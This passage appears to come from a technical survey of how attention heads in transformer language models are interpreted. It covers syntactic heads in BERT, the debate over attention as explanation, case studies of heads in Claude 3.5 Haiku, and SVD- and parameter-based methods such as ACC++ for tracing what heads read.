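Picking the best of several hundred heads inflates the score somewhat, but the random model's low scores suggest that this effect is small. The fixed-offset rule is a much stronger baseline, coming within 8 points of the best head for adjectives in both studies. For noun compounds such as "stock market", Clark and colleagues measured 70.4% for the best head and 70.2% for the rule, so this score gives no reason to think that the head does more than attend to the next word. But the same head was also best for passive auxiliaries, where it scored 82.5% against 40.5% for the rule, so it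 evidently does more than that.

No single head could parse whole sentences. The best one in Clark and colleagues' study found 34.5% of all governors, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word. Htut and colleagues built complete trees from the weights of single heads, but these were not much better than a chain linking each word to its neighbour. Combining heads worked better. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier on word vectors and the attention weights of all 144 heads, and it found 77% of governors. A classifier with word vectors and distances but no attention weights found 58%.

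These scores also don't reliably indicate how capable a model is. RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT, does better than BERT on a wide range of language tasks, but its best heads scored lower than BERT's in Htut and colleagues' test, at 69.3% for objects and 74.4% for determiners.

For nearly all the relations that Clark and colleagues list, the best head attended from the dependent to its governor, which for a determiner or an adjective usually means attending forwards. GPT-2 and similar models cannot attend forwards, so in them a noun would have to attend back to its determiner. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) adapts the method to these models, where each pair of words has only one attention weight. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) still cites specialised heads as evidence that language models process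 syntax in a nearly discrete way.

### Heads that cover part of a relation

A head may score well below 100% because it is unreliable, or because it handles only some cases of a relation. *Universal Dependencies According to BERT* (Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček, 2020) found heads that divide a relation by distance. In BERT-base, head 9 in layer 3 attended from an adjective to its noun when the two were at most two positions apart. Head 10 in layer 7 handled longer distances, such as from "stable" to "economy" in "a stable, green economy". Two other heads divided the relation between verbs and their objects in the same way.

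The researchers therefore averaged the attention of up to four heads for each relation. They chose the heads on one set of sentences and tested them on another, so the choice could not inflate the scores. Accuracy from verbs to their subjects rose from 62.7% with one head to 76.0% with four. A fixed offset scored 45.8%. Across 12 relations within a clause, average accuracy was 52.8% for the fixed offset, 67.8% for one head and 74.1% for four.

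A head whose queries and keys only matched "is an adjective" with "is a noun" would also pair the two when they were four words apart. For the short-range head, either the score also depends on distance, or the words in between compete for its attention.

The researchers also found heads that were too general for a single grammatical label. Some of the heads that attended from adjectives to their nouns also attended from determiners to nouns and from auxiliaries to verbs. These heads tended to attend to the main word of a phrase, regardless of part of speech. Someone who had tested only adjectives might have called them adjective heads.

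The scores also depend on the annotation scheme. In "cat is an animal", the standard Universal Dependencies scheme makes "animal" the governor of "cat", but BERT's heads tended to link "cat" with "is". Limisiewicz and colleagues changed this rule to match the heads, and changed two other rules. The changes raised the four-head score for subjects from 70.1% to 76.0%, but raised the fixed-offset score much more, from 24.6% to 45.8%.

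### Position, token identity and sinks

If a head attends from verbs to their subjects more often than a fixed offset would predict, it may read grammatical features, but other mechanisms can produce the same pattern.

A head might prefer certain distances without always picking the same one, for example by favouring nearby words. A fixed-offset rule doesn't represent such heads. Distance also affects how well probes can recover grammatical relations from the residual stream. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs*, trained probes to reconstruct dependency trees from the stream vectors of five models. Accuracy dropped steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off. Most of the variation in accuracy between relations followed from how far apart the related words usually are and how varied their governors are. A stricter test than the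 fixed offset would compare words at the same distance, such as two nouns that each come three words before a verb, where only one is the verb's subject.

A head may also respond to particular words rather than to a general feature. Most English determiners are "the" or "a", so a head could score highly on determiners just by pairing those two tokens with nouns. Clark and colleagues controlled for this in their test of coreference, the task of finding an earlier mention of the same person or thing. Head 4 in layer 5 chose a correct mention 65% of the time, compared with 52% for a rule that picks the nearest mention with the same main word. For proper names the head scored only 6 points higher than the rule (73% against 67%), so most of its success there could come from matching identical words. For common nouns it scored 18 points higher (58% against 40%), and the researchers suggest that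 it can match synonyms.

Attention sinks make both attention patterns and the scores based on them harder to interpret. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of all attention goes to the special separator tokens that mark the end of each text. Clark and colleagues think that a head attends to separators when its function doesn't apply to the current word. In their direct-object head, for example, words other than nouns attend mostly to a separator. Their view is supported by the finding that, from layer 5 on, small changes in the attention to separators hardly affect BERT's predictions. When scoring heads, the researchers ignored separators and took the word with the most attention among the rest. A head could therefore count as correct while giving the right word only a small share of its attention, though the researchers report that including separators made little difference for most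 heads.

For models that generate text, *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that a model trained with a start token always in first place loses its sink when that token is removed. A model trained without one forms a slightly weaker sink at whatever token comes first. In English, the first token often belongs to the subject, so a verb's attention to the sink can look like attention to its subject. Attention to a sink may still be meaningful, since *BOS Summary* (2026) cites a recent analysis which found that sinks carry information about the whole text and affect the output.

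### The dispute over attention as explanation

Even if a description of a pattern is right, the pattern may not matter for the model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks, an older architecture, with one layer of attention on top. For a negative film review, their network put most weight on "waste", but different weights, concentrated on "was", gave practically the same prediction. In general, attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, and shuffling them often changed the prediction little. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a second explanation does not make the first one false. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had picked new weights for each text without showing that any trained model would produce them. On some datasets, uniform weights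 worked almost as well as learned ones, so there was little for attention to explain. On others, Wiegreffe and Pinter managed to train networks that gave the same predictions with different attention, but the new weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had, and they were usually less informative. A simple classifier that used the original weights to decide which words to count scored 0.905 on film reviews (F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1), compared with 0.700 when it used the altered ones.

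Both sides mostly tested text classification, which depends little on attention. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that uniform weights do much more damage in machine translation, so the results may not carry over. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) also concludes that attention weights often fail to identify the inputs that matter most to a decision. Clark and colleagues responded that they wanted to know what a model has learned, and that a head that tracks a syntactic relation is a finding even if a given prediction does not depend on it. The dispute is about whether the model uses the attention. Even if we knew that "waste" influenced a prediction, we would still not know which of its features attracted the attention.

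More recent evidence on transformers is mixed. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied four heads in GPT-2 small that attend from verbs to their subjects more often than a head attending at a fixed offset would. They used 48 test sentences similar to "The flower by the bed is", where "blooming" fits the subject and "made" fits the other noun. They forced all four heads to attend only to "bed" from the verb. On a scale where 1 means that the model continues as if "flower" were the only noun and 0 as if "bed" were, the average fell from 0.94 to 0.72. The four heads did not have a significantly larger effect than four random ones on this measure, but they did on a measure that covers all possible next words. The heads have some influence, but GPT-2 evidently also tracks the subject in other ways.

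### One task and ordinary text

The treebank studies start from a relation and look for a head that fits it, without examining what else the head does. Research on ordinary text has repeatedly found additional behaviours. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes heads that continue ordered sequences, such as by raising the probability of "Tuesday" after "Monday". On ordinary text, one such head also helped complete acronyms, copied earlier tokens, and favoured items that come later in a sequence but not immediately next.

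*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examines all the heads in GPT-2 small by grouping the SAE features that each head contributes to. Only 14 of the 144 heads appeared to have a single role, so about 90% would have at least two, though the method could have missed some single-purpose heads. The researchers confirmed two roles for one head in layer 10 without using SAEs. They built a dataset for each role and removed the layer's heads one at a time. Removing this head did the most damage on both datasets. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) suggests that a head may have no fixed role, because what it contributes depends on which other heads are active.

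*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for studying such heads and applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The tool displays the texts on which a head is most active, and it can split an attention score into contributions from pairs of learned features, as Kamath and colleagues did earlier. In June 2026, Lin and Chanin announced a version on the website Neuronpedia that covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models (*HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*).

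One simple use of attention patterns is to find induction heads. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head attends from the second "A" to "B" and copies it. Luger and colleagues scored every head by its average attention on such exact repeats. Induction heads in early layers often matched identical tokens, but those in middle layers matched more loosely. Some matched words across languages, and others matched opposites or family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". The score was not designed to detect these looser matches.

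One of these heads attended based on rhyme. In a poem, it attended from the last token of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", though "gleam" had not occurred before. A query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound contributed most to the attention score. The head was unusual only in where it attended, since it then copied the line break as any induction head would.

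### A head with three behaviours

Anthropic had already studied an early-layer head in Haiku that helps measure the length of a line of text. It attends from each line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues looked at the head's patterns on ordinary text and found two more behaviours. Haiku's tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens ("1776" becomes "1" and "776"), and the head attends from the second token to the first. It also attends between the parts of long words, for instance from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

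The three behaviours could still be a single behaviour within the head if it represented all these tokens similarly. To check, Luger and colleagues took the token pairs for which the head's output was largest. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to the head's queries, keys and outputs. In all three sets, the vectors formed separate clusters for years, split words and line breaks. The researchers treat PCA only as a source of hypotheses, because vectors can differ in ways that do not affect attention scores. But the clusters and the attention patterns together made them fairly confident that the behaviours are separate.

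When the researchers put one year after another into the same prompt, the head attended strongly from the second part of the year to the first for 1000 to 1986, but not for 1987 to 1999. The texts they had looked at before this test fitted a simpler description, that the second part of any year attends to the first. So did the feature contributions, which paired "the current token is 1" at the key with the three-digit ending at the query.

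This result also counts against the simpler explanation that the head is a previous-token head, which would fit its attention to the token immediately before in both years and split words. In "1986" and "1987", the "1" is the same token at the same distance. Only the query differs, so something about the ending must affect the score.

### A head for more than answers

Another head in Haiku was known to help answer multiple-choice questions by attending to the correct option and copying its label. None of the texts on which it was most active contained a multiple-choice question. The attention patterns gave only a vague idea of what the head was doing, which Luger and colleagues say is typical of middle layers. PCA did not help either, because the head's queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud.

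The feature contributions were more informative. In a multiple-choice question, a query feature for being about to give an answer paired with a key feature for the correct answer. Similar pairs appeared when the model classified a text's sentiment and when it continued a dialogue between two speakers. The individual features differed each time, but in each case the key features marked some content as relevant, and the query features indicated that the model was about to produce content of that kind.

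The head could therefore have one general function or many separate ones that happen to look alike. To find out, the researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and checked which other features were then close to it. The closest ones also marked relevant content, but in other contexts. These features were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, so the key matrix brought them together. The query side gave a similar result. In a similar analysis of the line-length head's year behaviour, the features with the strongest connections were all about years.

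Their best guess is that the head has one function, helping the model repeat earlier content by identifying what the model is about to mention. They are not sure, because they examined only a few examples and cannot yet describe the function precisely enough to test it on the rest. The example shows how a test set can determine a head's name. In a multiple-choice question, the correct answer is also the relevant content, so the attention pattern would look the same whichever of the two the head responds to.

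### A head that attends to what does not belong

A third head in Haiku attended mostly between names of places, people and teams. In a text about basketball, it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. If the head linked teams with their players, it should have attended from "Nets" to "Kidd" instead.

Luger and colleagues therefore wrote sentences in which one item did not belong. From "Madrid", the head attended to "Messi", who never played for Real Madrid, rather than "Modrić", who did. From "Europe", it attended to "Zambia", the only country in the list outside Europe. They then generated 185 sentences, each listing five cities as being in one country when one of them was not. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city, compared with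 the 20% expected by chance.

The queries and keys had a matching structure. The researchers computed a query for each country from a short phrase naming it, and a key for each city from a similar phrase. They then subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key. A country's query had an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with the keys of other cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities were slightly similar (+0.17), so the head's matrices reverse the sign of the similarity. The researchers call this same-set suppression because the head lowers the scores of the country's own cities and barely changes those of other cities.

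Subtracting the averages removes any general preference for certain cities, which makes this stronger evidence of matching. The sign of −0.47 is more informative than its exact value, because rewriting the two weight matrices in an equivalent form can change the angle but not the sign of the dot product.

Same-set suppression also helped explain why, in a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87. The word "a" has nothing to do with countries, so someone looking only at the tokens might have dismissed the weight as noise or an attention sink.

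When Luger and colleagues split up the score, the largest contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature at the query and a Zambian feature at the key. To test this, they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and the weight on "a" fell to 0.08. It was 0.10 with "Lusaka", the capital of Zambia, and mostly higher with the other 51 African countries (median 0.27). Since "a" comes before the replaced word, the replacement could not change its key, so the difference must come from the new query.

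The Zambian feature at "a" came from "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian non-profit organisation mentioned earlier in the text. Another head, in an earlier layer, attended from "a" to "chikumbuso" and wrote Zambian features into the residual stream at "a". The later head then read those features through its keys, an arrangement Elhage and colleagues call K-composition. An attention plot labels each position with its token, but by the middle layers the vector there may also contain information from many other positions.

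The account is incomplete. A median of 0.27 is far below 0.87, so a mismatch between countries cannot be the only reason for the strong attention from "Ivory". The roles also differ. In the test sentences, a country attended to the city that did not fit, but here the country that does not fit attends to a position associated with Zambia. Some of the texts on which the head was most active are not about places, and in others it attends between places in the same region. Luger and colleagues believe that they have isolated only part of what the head does.

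### What attention weights can settle

The softmax formula makes it possible to recover differences between scores from the weights. For a query at position $i$ and two keys at positions $j$ and $k$,

$$\ln\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}} = s_{ij} - s_{ik}$$

We can therefore recover a query's scores from its attention pattern, except for a constant added to all of them. But each score is a sum over many pairs of features, and the pattern shows only the total. In "The keys to the cabinet were", the invented head gave "keys" 4 points more than "cabinet" because "keys" and "were" are both plural. A head that preferred the word four places back, or the token "keys" itself, could produce the same difference. More sentences help only if they include words that have some of these properties but not others, and in ordinary text the properties often occur together.

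Patterns are better at refuting a description. The year sweep showed that the line-length head does not treat all years from 1000 to 1999 alike, and the basketball text contradicted the idea that the head for places and people links players to their teams. But a low weight does not always mean a low score. A head could attend to one kind of token when it is present and to another kind otherwise, by giving the first kind higher scores. In a text that contains both, the second kind would receive little attention even though the head responds to it. Luger and colleagues note that they have so far studied one query and one key at a time, which cannot reveal this competition. Before rejecting a description because a token received little attention, one should check whether another token outscored it.

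## Evidence from the weights

Unlike an attention pattern, the query–key matrix holds information about individual pairs of features, and researchers can examine it without running the model. If they know the feature directions $f$ and $g$, they only need to calculate $f^\top W_{QK}\, g$. Usually they don't know which directions to try, so they split the matrix into simple parts and then look for a meaning in each.

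### The singular value decomposition

The usual way to split the matrix is the singular value decomposition (SVD):

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{r=1}^{d_k} \sigma_r\, u_r w_r^\top$$

Each term pairs a query-side direction $u_r$ with a key-side direction $w_r$. All of them have length one. The query-side directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the key-side directions, but the two members of a pair can form any angle. The singular value $\sigma_r$, which is never negative, gives the strength of the pair. For the tokens at positions $i$ and $j$, the pair adds

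$$\frac{\sigma_r\,(u_r \cdot x_i)(w_r \cdot x_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

to the attention score. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such pairs, and apart from bias terms their contributions add up to the full score.

The invented head that linked "were" to "keys" had the matrix $3\,vn^\top + 2\,pp^\top$, which is already in this form. Its stronger pair has "is a verb" at the query and "is a noun" at the key, and its weaker pair has grammatical number at both. Reversing the signs of both $u_r$ and $w_r$ leaves the matrix unchanged, so which end of a singular direction counts as positive is arbitrary. The number pair raises the score equally for two plural words and for two singular words.

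The SVD depends only on the product $W_{QK}$, so it stays the same when one rewrites $W_Q$ and $W_K$ in an equivalent form. However, it is not always unique. If both terms of the invented matrix had strength 2, one could also write it as

$$2\,(vn^\top + pp^\top) = (v+p)(n+p)^\top + (v-p)(n-p)^\top$$

After rescaling to length one, these directions form an equally valid SVD, but each now mixes part of speech with number. When singular values are close but not equal, the SVD is unique, though small changes in the weights can change the directions a lot. In models with RoPE, the SVD of $W_{QK}$ describes the head exactly only when the query and key are at the same position, unless one rotates the stream vectors first, as Franco and colleagues do.

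### One direction between two heads

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, used the SVD to study how one head influences where another attends. They started from the composition score, a measure that Elhage and colleagues had proposed:

$$\frac{\lVert W_1 W_2 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_1 \rVert_F\, \lVert W_2 \rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $W_1$ is the product of an earlier head's value and output matrices, and $W_2$ is, for example, a later head's query–key matrix. The score is high if the later head reads from the directions that the earlier head writes to.

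The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small provided test cases with known answers. One of its name movers is head 9.9 (head 9 in layer 9, counting both from zero). Four "inhibition heads" in layers 7 and 8 write to the last token, and head 9.9 uses their output in its query, which makes it attend less to the repeated name. The composition scores did not reveal this link, and pairs of heads that work together did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

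Merullo and colleagues then split the earlier head's matrix into its 64 singular components and scored each one against head 9.9. One component of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average for that head, and a single component also dominated in the other inhibition heads. This was not visible in the whole-head score because the square of that score is a weighted average of the squared component scores, so one strong component among 64 can have little effect on it.

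To check that these components matter, the researchers set one singular value at a time to zero and ran the edited model on IOI sentences. They measured head 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Removing the highest-scoring component of a single inhibition head usually reduced this difference by 7–14%, but the effect was small for head 7.3.

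They also replaced a head's output with a vector along one component's output direction and varied its size. On 200 sentences, half with the correct name first, one end of the direction shifted head 9.9's attention away from the first name and the other end shifted it away from the second, whichever name was correct. The query of head 9.9 therefore depends on a signal about the order of the names that is independent of what the names are. The model's output also depends on this mechanism, since intervening on it often improved accuracy by more than 20% on a task that requires recalling an item from a list.

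This is limited evidence about matching for two reasons. The SVD decomposes what the earlier head transports but not head 9.9's own $W_{QK}$, so the analysis identifies a query-side direction but not the corresponding key direction. Merullo and colleagues also looked for a similar low-dimensional signal from previous-token heads to the keys of induction heads but did not find one.

### Strong pairs that text does not use

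A large singular value shows that a head could amplify a pair of directions. It does not show that tokens in real text differ along them. Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, therefore combined the weights with data. They ran each model on sample inputs, measured how much the stream vectors varied along $u_r$ and along $w_r$, and ranked the pairs by

$$\sigma_r \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(u_r \cdot x)\;\mathrm{Var}(w_r \cdot x)}$$

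They tested the ranking by deleting the lowest-ranked pairs. In the layers of RoBERTa-base with the most apparent redundancy, discarding more than half of the average head's pairs lowered F1 on a question-answering test by 0.16 points out of 100. Llama-2-7B's perplexity rose from 5.47 to 5.58 when they cut pairs from four such layers, and to 8.11 when they cut pairs from four other layers.

The formula misses some of the features a head reads. If a pair has constant queries and varying keys, the head reads a feature of the key through it, but the formula gives the pair an importance of zero. Sanyal and colleagues justify the formula by noting that if all keys have the same value along $w_r$, the pair adds the same amount to every score and the softmax cancels it. That is correct without RoPE, but it only covers pairs with constant keys.

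### Few directions per score

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, looked at individual scores instead of whole matrices. They calculated how much each of the 64 singular pairs contributed, positively or negatively, to the score for a given head and pair of tokens. They then found the largest set of contributions whose sum was zero or less, treated it as noise, and kept the rest.

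For example, suppose the contributions are 5, 3, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, −0.3, −0.4 and −0.5, which add up to 8. The last six cancel out, so the rule keeps the 5 and the 3. In GPT-2 small on 256 IOI prompts, the rule typically kept 20 contributions or fewer, and often only two or three. Which ones it kept depended on the input. A composition score cannot show this because it uses only the weights.

Franco and Crovella limited this analysis to cases where a head gave more than half of its attention to one token, and excluded attention to the first token, so the results describe heads with a clear target. The results also explain only the size of a score. A singular pair that raised every token's score equally would therefore count as signal, even though the softmax cancels that increase.

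### From directions to signals

Franco and colleagues corrected this in ACC++, a method that traces which earlier parts of a model caused a head to attend to a particular token. ACC++ builds on attention-causal communication (ACC).

ACC++ starts with one head and one pair of tokens with strong attention between them. At the query position, it projects the token's embedding and the output of every earlier head and feed-forward layer onto each of the head's query-side singular directions. Each pairing of one of these components with a direction is a candidate signal, which gives about 7,500 candidates for head 9.9 in GPT-2 small.

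The next step uses integrated gradients to rank the candidates by how much they contribute to the attention weight. This technique scales the candidates from a baseline to their actual size and adds up the weight's sensitivity to each one along the way. ACC++ then removes candidates one at a time from the top of the ranking and recalculates the softmax after each removal. It stops when the weight falls below a threshold, and the candidates it has removed are the signals.

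A similar search uses the key-side directions to find the signals on the key side. It has to consider the stream vectors of every token the head could attend to, because the softmax makes each token's attention weight depend on all of their scores.

To trace a whole circuit, Franco and colleagues start with the components that directly affect the answer's logit and repeat the search upstream until no attention remains to explain. This requires only one run of the model. The removals take place in the score formula, so other components cannot compensate for them. For the same reason, a signal is evidence that the head reads a direction but does not show whether the output depends on it. They also removed some of the signals from actual runs on the IOI task. This often affected performance measurably, although the stream vectors hardly changed (cosine similarity to the originals was close to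 0.99).

The circuits are smaller than those from ACC. The table gives their average sizes for IOI, choosing a gendered pronoun, and completing a range of years with a later year. Nodes are model components and edges are signals.

| Task | Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
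| IOI | Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| Pronoun | GPT-2 small | 114 | 27 | 263 | 28 |
| Pronoun | Pythia-160M | 63 | 33 | 132 | 52 |
| Pronoun | Gemma-2 2B | 121 | 8 | 806 | 7 |
| Later year | GPT-2 small | 176 | 45 | 594 | 81 |
| Later year | Pythia-160M | 78 | 43 | 177 | 88 |

The number of nodes falls by 38% to 93%. Franco and colleagues attribute the reduction to two changes from ACC, which replaced the softmax with a linear approximation and selected components and directions separately, so it also kept combinations that contributed nothing.

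A smaller circuit is easier to study, but its size is not evidence that it is right. ACC++ stops as soon as the weight is below the threshold, so it leaves out signals that also raised the weight but whose removal was not needed to reach the threshold. The researchers set the threshold with a rule of thumb for each model and dataset, which they list among the method's limitations. The tracing also stops at feed-forward layers, so it does not explain why such a layer wrote a signal.

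### What the signals mean

Franco and colleagues tried to describe every signal from 100 IOI prompts in words. For each signal, they searched a large text collection for the token pairs on which it was strongest and had a language model propose a short description. A language-model judge then checked whether the description fit each context in a mix of these strongest contexts and random ones. They counted a signal as interpretable if the judge accepted its description significantly more often for the strongest contexts than for the random ones, after correcting for multiple tests.

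| Model | Signals tested | Interpretable | Judge's median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 13,406 | 63% | 0.70 |
| Pythia-160M | 15,316 | 50% | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 22,223 | 31% | 0.60 |

The median accuracy for SAE features in earlier research was 0.76. The criterion is lenient, since a description only has to do better than chance. The researchers say it separates signal from noise but doesn't measure how good a description is. In Gemma, the largest of the three models, more than two-thirds of the signals failed even this test.

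Some descriptions suggest a match between features. In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads in GPT-2 wrote a signal to "Kelly". The language model described this signal as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 wrote the same feature to the final "to", and head 9.9 then attended from that token to "Kelly".

When the correct name came first, head 9.9 received different signals, whose descriptions were more general, such as "structural or sequence-completing token". Its query-side signals for the two name orders had a negative cosine similarity. This agrees with Merullo and colleagues' finding that the two ends of one direction represented the two positions. Both studies examined the same head on the same task, but they decomposed different matrices.

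The same component can therefore read different features on different prompts. In GPT-2, the IOI circuits fell into two groups according to the order of the names, and in Pythia-160M they grouped by the wording of the sentence. In mGPT, a multilingual model, prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese used many of the same components but partly different signals. The signals were more similar in more closely related languages, though four languages give only six pairs to compare.

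### Must the directions be perpendicular?

Singular directions on the same side, query or key, are always perpendicular to each other, but features in superposition overlap. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, point out that several features can align with singular directions only if those features are nearly perpendicular, and they call this surprising.

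Suppose a head matches a query feature $a$ with "noun" at the key, and a query feature $b$ with "plural" at the key, each with strength 3. Suppose also that $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular, but the directions for "noun" and "plural" have a cosine similarity of 0.6, as they might if most plural words are nouns. The SVD of this head has singular values of about 3.8 and 1.9. The stronger key-side direction lies halfway between "noun" and "plural", and the weaker one lies along the difference between them, so neither is one of the key features the head matches.

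The main argument that singular directions align with features is that heads use these directions sparsely. If the directions were unrelated to features, we would expect a typical attention score to be spread over many of them. Franco and Crovella found that only a few contribute to each score, and Franco and colleagues report that most ACC++ signals use a single one. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* proves that the alignment must occur under certain conditions, and makes predictions that held in a toy model, GPT-2 and Pythia.

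Sparse use shows that a few directions account for most of a score, but each of them may still combine several features. In the invented head, if the query contains only $a$ and the key only "noun", the score before scaling is 3, with 2.4 from the stronger singular pair and 0.6 from the weaker one. A single direction accounts for 80% of the score, yet it responds equally to nouns and plurals. ACC++ would also report one direction here if removing it were enough to bring the attention below the threshold. Directions that combine features could be one reason why so many signals in Gemma have no good description.

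### Splitting the weights by what they do

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, dropped the requirement that directions be perpendicular. They trained a language model with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer, and split its weight matrices into rank-one parts. Each part reads from one direction and writes to one direction. A matrix can have more parts than its rank, so the directions can overlap.

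Since countless such splits exist, the researchers trained the parts to meet several conditions. The parts of a matrix must add up to the original matrix, apart from a small remainder. For each token, a separate network predicts every part's causal importance, which is 0 if removing the part leaves the model's output unchanged and 1 if it doesn't. Training favours splits in which few parts are important at a time and each part is important on few tokens. Removing any combination of unimportant parts should also leave the output unchanged, even a combination chosen to change the output most, though the finished split meets this last condition only to a limited extent.

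The result had about 10,000 active parts, of which 205 on average were important at a given token. When the researchers allowed between half and four times as many parts, the number in use hardly changed, which suggests that this number depends more on the model than on the settings. But the split is far from complete. Running the model with only the important parts raised its prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Some parts also seemed to have two unrelated functions, one for each end of the direction they read.

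In each layer, the query matrices of all six heads form one large matrix, and so do the key matrices. A query part therefore reads one direction from the stream and can write to the queries of several heads. Write $V^Q_c$ for the direction that query part $c$ reads and $U^{Q,h}_c$ for what it writes to the query of head $h$, with similar symbols for key part $d$. Before division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the attention score of head $h$ is then, apart from the remainder,

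$$\sum_c \sum_d\, (V^Q_c \cdot x_i)\,\big(U^{Q,h}_c \cdot R_{j-i}\, U^{K,h}_d\big)\,(V^K_d \cdot x_j)$$

The middle factor gives the *static interaction strength* of the two parts. It depends on the head and, because the model uses RoPE, on the distance between the tokens, but not on the text. Bushnaq and colleagues rescale this factor to make parts comparable and take its sign from the parts' average activity on real text, so the measure does not come purely from the weights. The full product, the *data-dependent interaction strength*, is the amount the two parts add to the score for a particular pair of tokens.

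A part's activity roughly corresponds to "present", its interaction strengths to "read" and its causal importance to "used". However, causal importance is predicted by a trained network, not measured in a separate experiment for each part.

### A detector for "it is" and "there is"

Bushnaq and colleagues studied the second of the four layers most closely. Its six heads use only 15 parts in total for their queries and 48 for their keys. One of the query parts is strongly active on copula verbs such as "is", "seems", "became" and "remain", which link a subject to a description.

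This activity alone did not make the part important. In "the challenge is enormous", the part was active on "is", but its predicted importance suggested that removing it would not affect the output. In "There is a theorem", it was important. Across many examples, the part mattered mainly when "it", "there" or "here" came before the verb. It usually did not matter after "she", "he" or "they".

A query part can raise an attention score only together with a key part, so the researchers used static interaction strengths to look for key parts that interact strongly with the query part, and found two. One is active on "it", in any spelling. The other is most active on "there" and also responds to "here" and "it". Both interactions are strongest in head 3 and weaker in head 5.

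The data-dependent strengths fit this explanation. When a copula verb follows "it", the query part at the verb and the key part at "it" together raise head 3's score, raise head 5's slightly, and barely affect the other heads' scores. When the verb follows "she", neither key part is active, so the query part has nothing to interact with. This is a match in the full sense, because the contribution requires one feature at the query and another at the key.

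The researchers first described the pattern in grammatical terms. English has an "it" that refers to nothing, as in "It is unusual", and a "there" that asserts existence, as in "There is a problem". But the key part for "it" was also important in sentences like "It is mine", where "it" refers to something. The pair therefore responds to "it" with a copula verb, whether or not "it" refers to something.

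The detector also responds when the two words do not belong together. In some texts, a copula verb attended to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, and the interaction could remain strong at long distances. Bushnaq and colleagues call the detector "overzealous". Neither part represents whether "it" is the subject of the verb. The invented head had the same weakness, linking "was" to "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet was". A treebank score could easily hide this, because "it" is the subject in most phrases like "it is".

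The parts of the value matrix that tend to be important when the two key parts are appear to carry both grammatical information and content. Bushnaq and colleagues did not trace how later layers use this information. Their account of the copula detector relies on interaction strengths and predicted importance, and they did not run a separate ablation of the pair.

### Pairs with a constant query

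Most attention scores in this layer involve at least one part that is almost always active. The part with the largest weights in the query matrix was important on 96.7% of tokens, and its counterpart in the key matrix on 99.8%. Their interaction is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, so heads attend to the previous token and others just before it. Since both parts are active on nearly every token, the words have little effect on this pattern, as in the slash heads of Cheng and colleagues.

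Bushnaq and colleagues tested this pair with an ablation. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query part had no visible effect on average attention. Removing the part affects all of its interactions, so this result alone does not isolate the pair's effect. The researchers therefore also subtracted only this pair's contribution from the attention scores of individual prompts, and attention to recent tokens disappeared in those prompts.

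The same query part interacts with a key part that is important on 16% of tokens, mainly punctuation, brackets and line breaks, but also words such as "the" and "and". This pair makes heads attend to earlier boundaries in the text. Because the query part is active whatever the current word is, the heads respond to a feature of the key without matching it to anything in the query. The importance formula of Sanyal and colleagues would underrate such a pair.

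| | Copula verb and "it" | Previous token | Syntax boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query part | Active on copula verbs | Almost always active | Almost always active (same part) |
| Key part | Active on "it" | Almost always active | Active on punctuation, brackets and some common words |
| Distance | Can be strong even when long | Short | Mostly longer, differs by head |
| Heads | Mainly head 3, some head 5 | Most heads, head 1 the most | Almost all |
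| Ablation | No | Yes | No separate one |

Pairs with a constant query can also supply information for a later match. Given "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with probability 0.547. In the second layer, "v" attends to "<" through both the previous-token pair and the boundary pair. In the third layer, the query at "v" depends partly on the information from this attention and interacts with key parts for opening brackets and similar marks.

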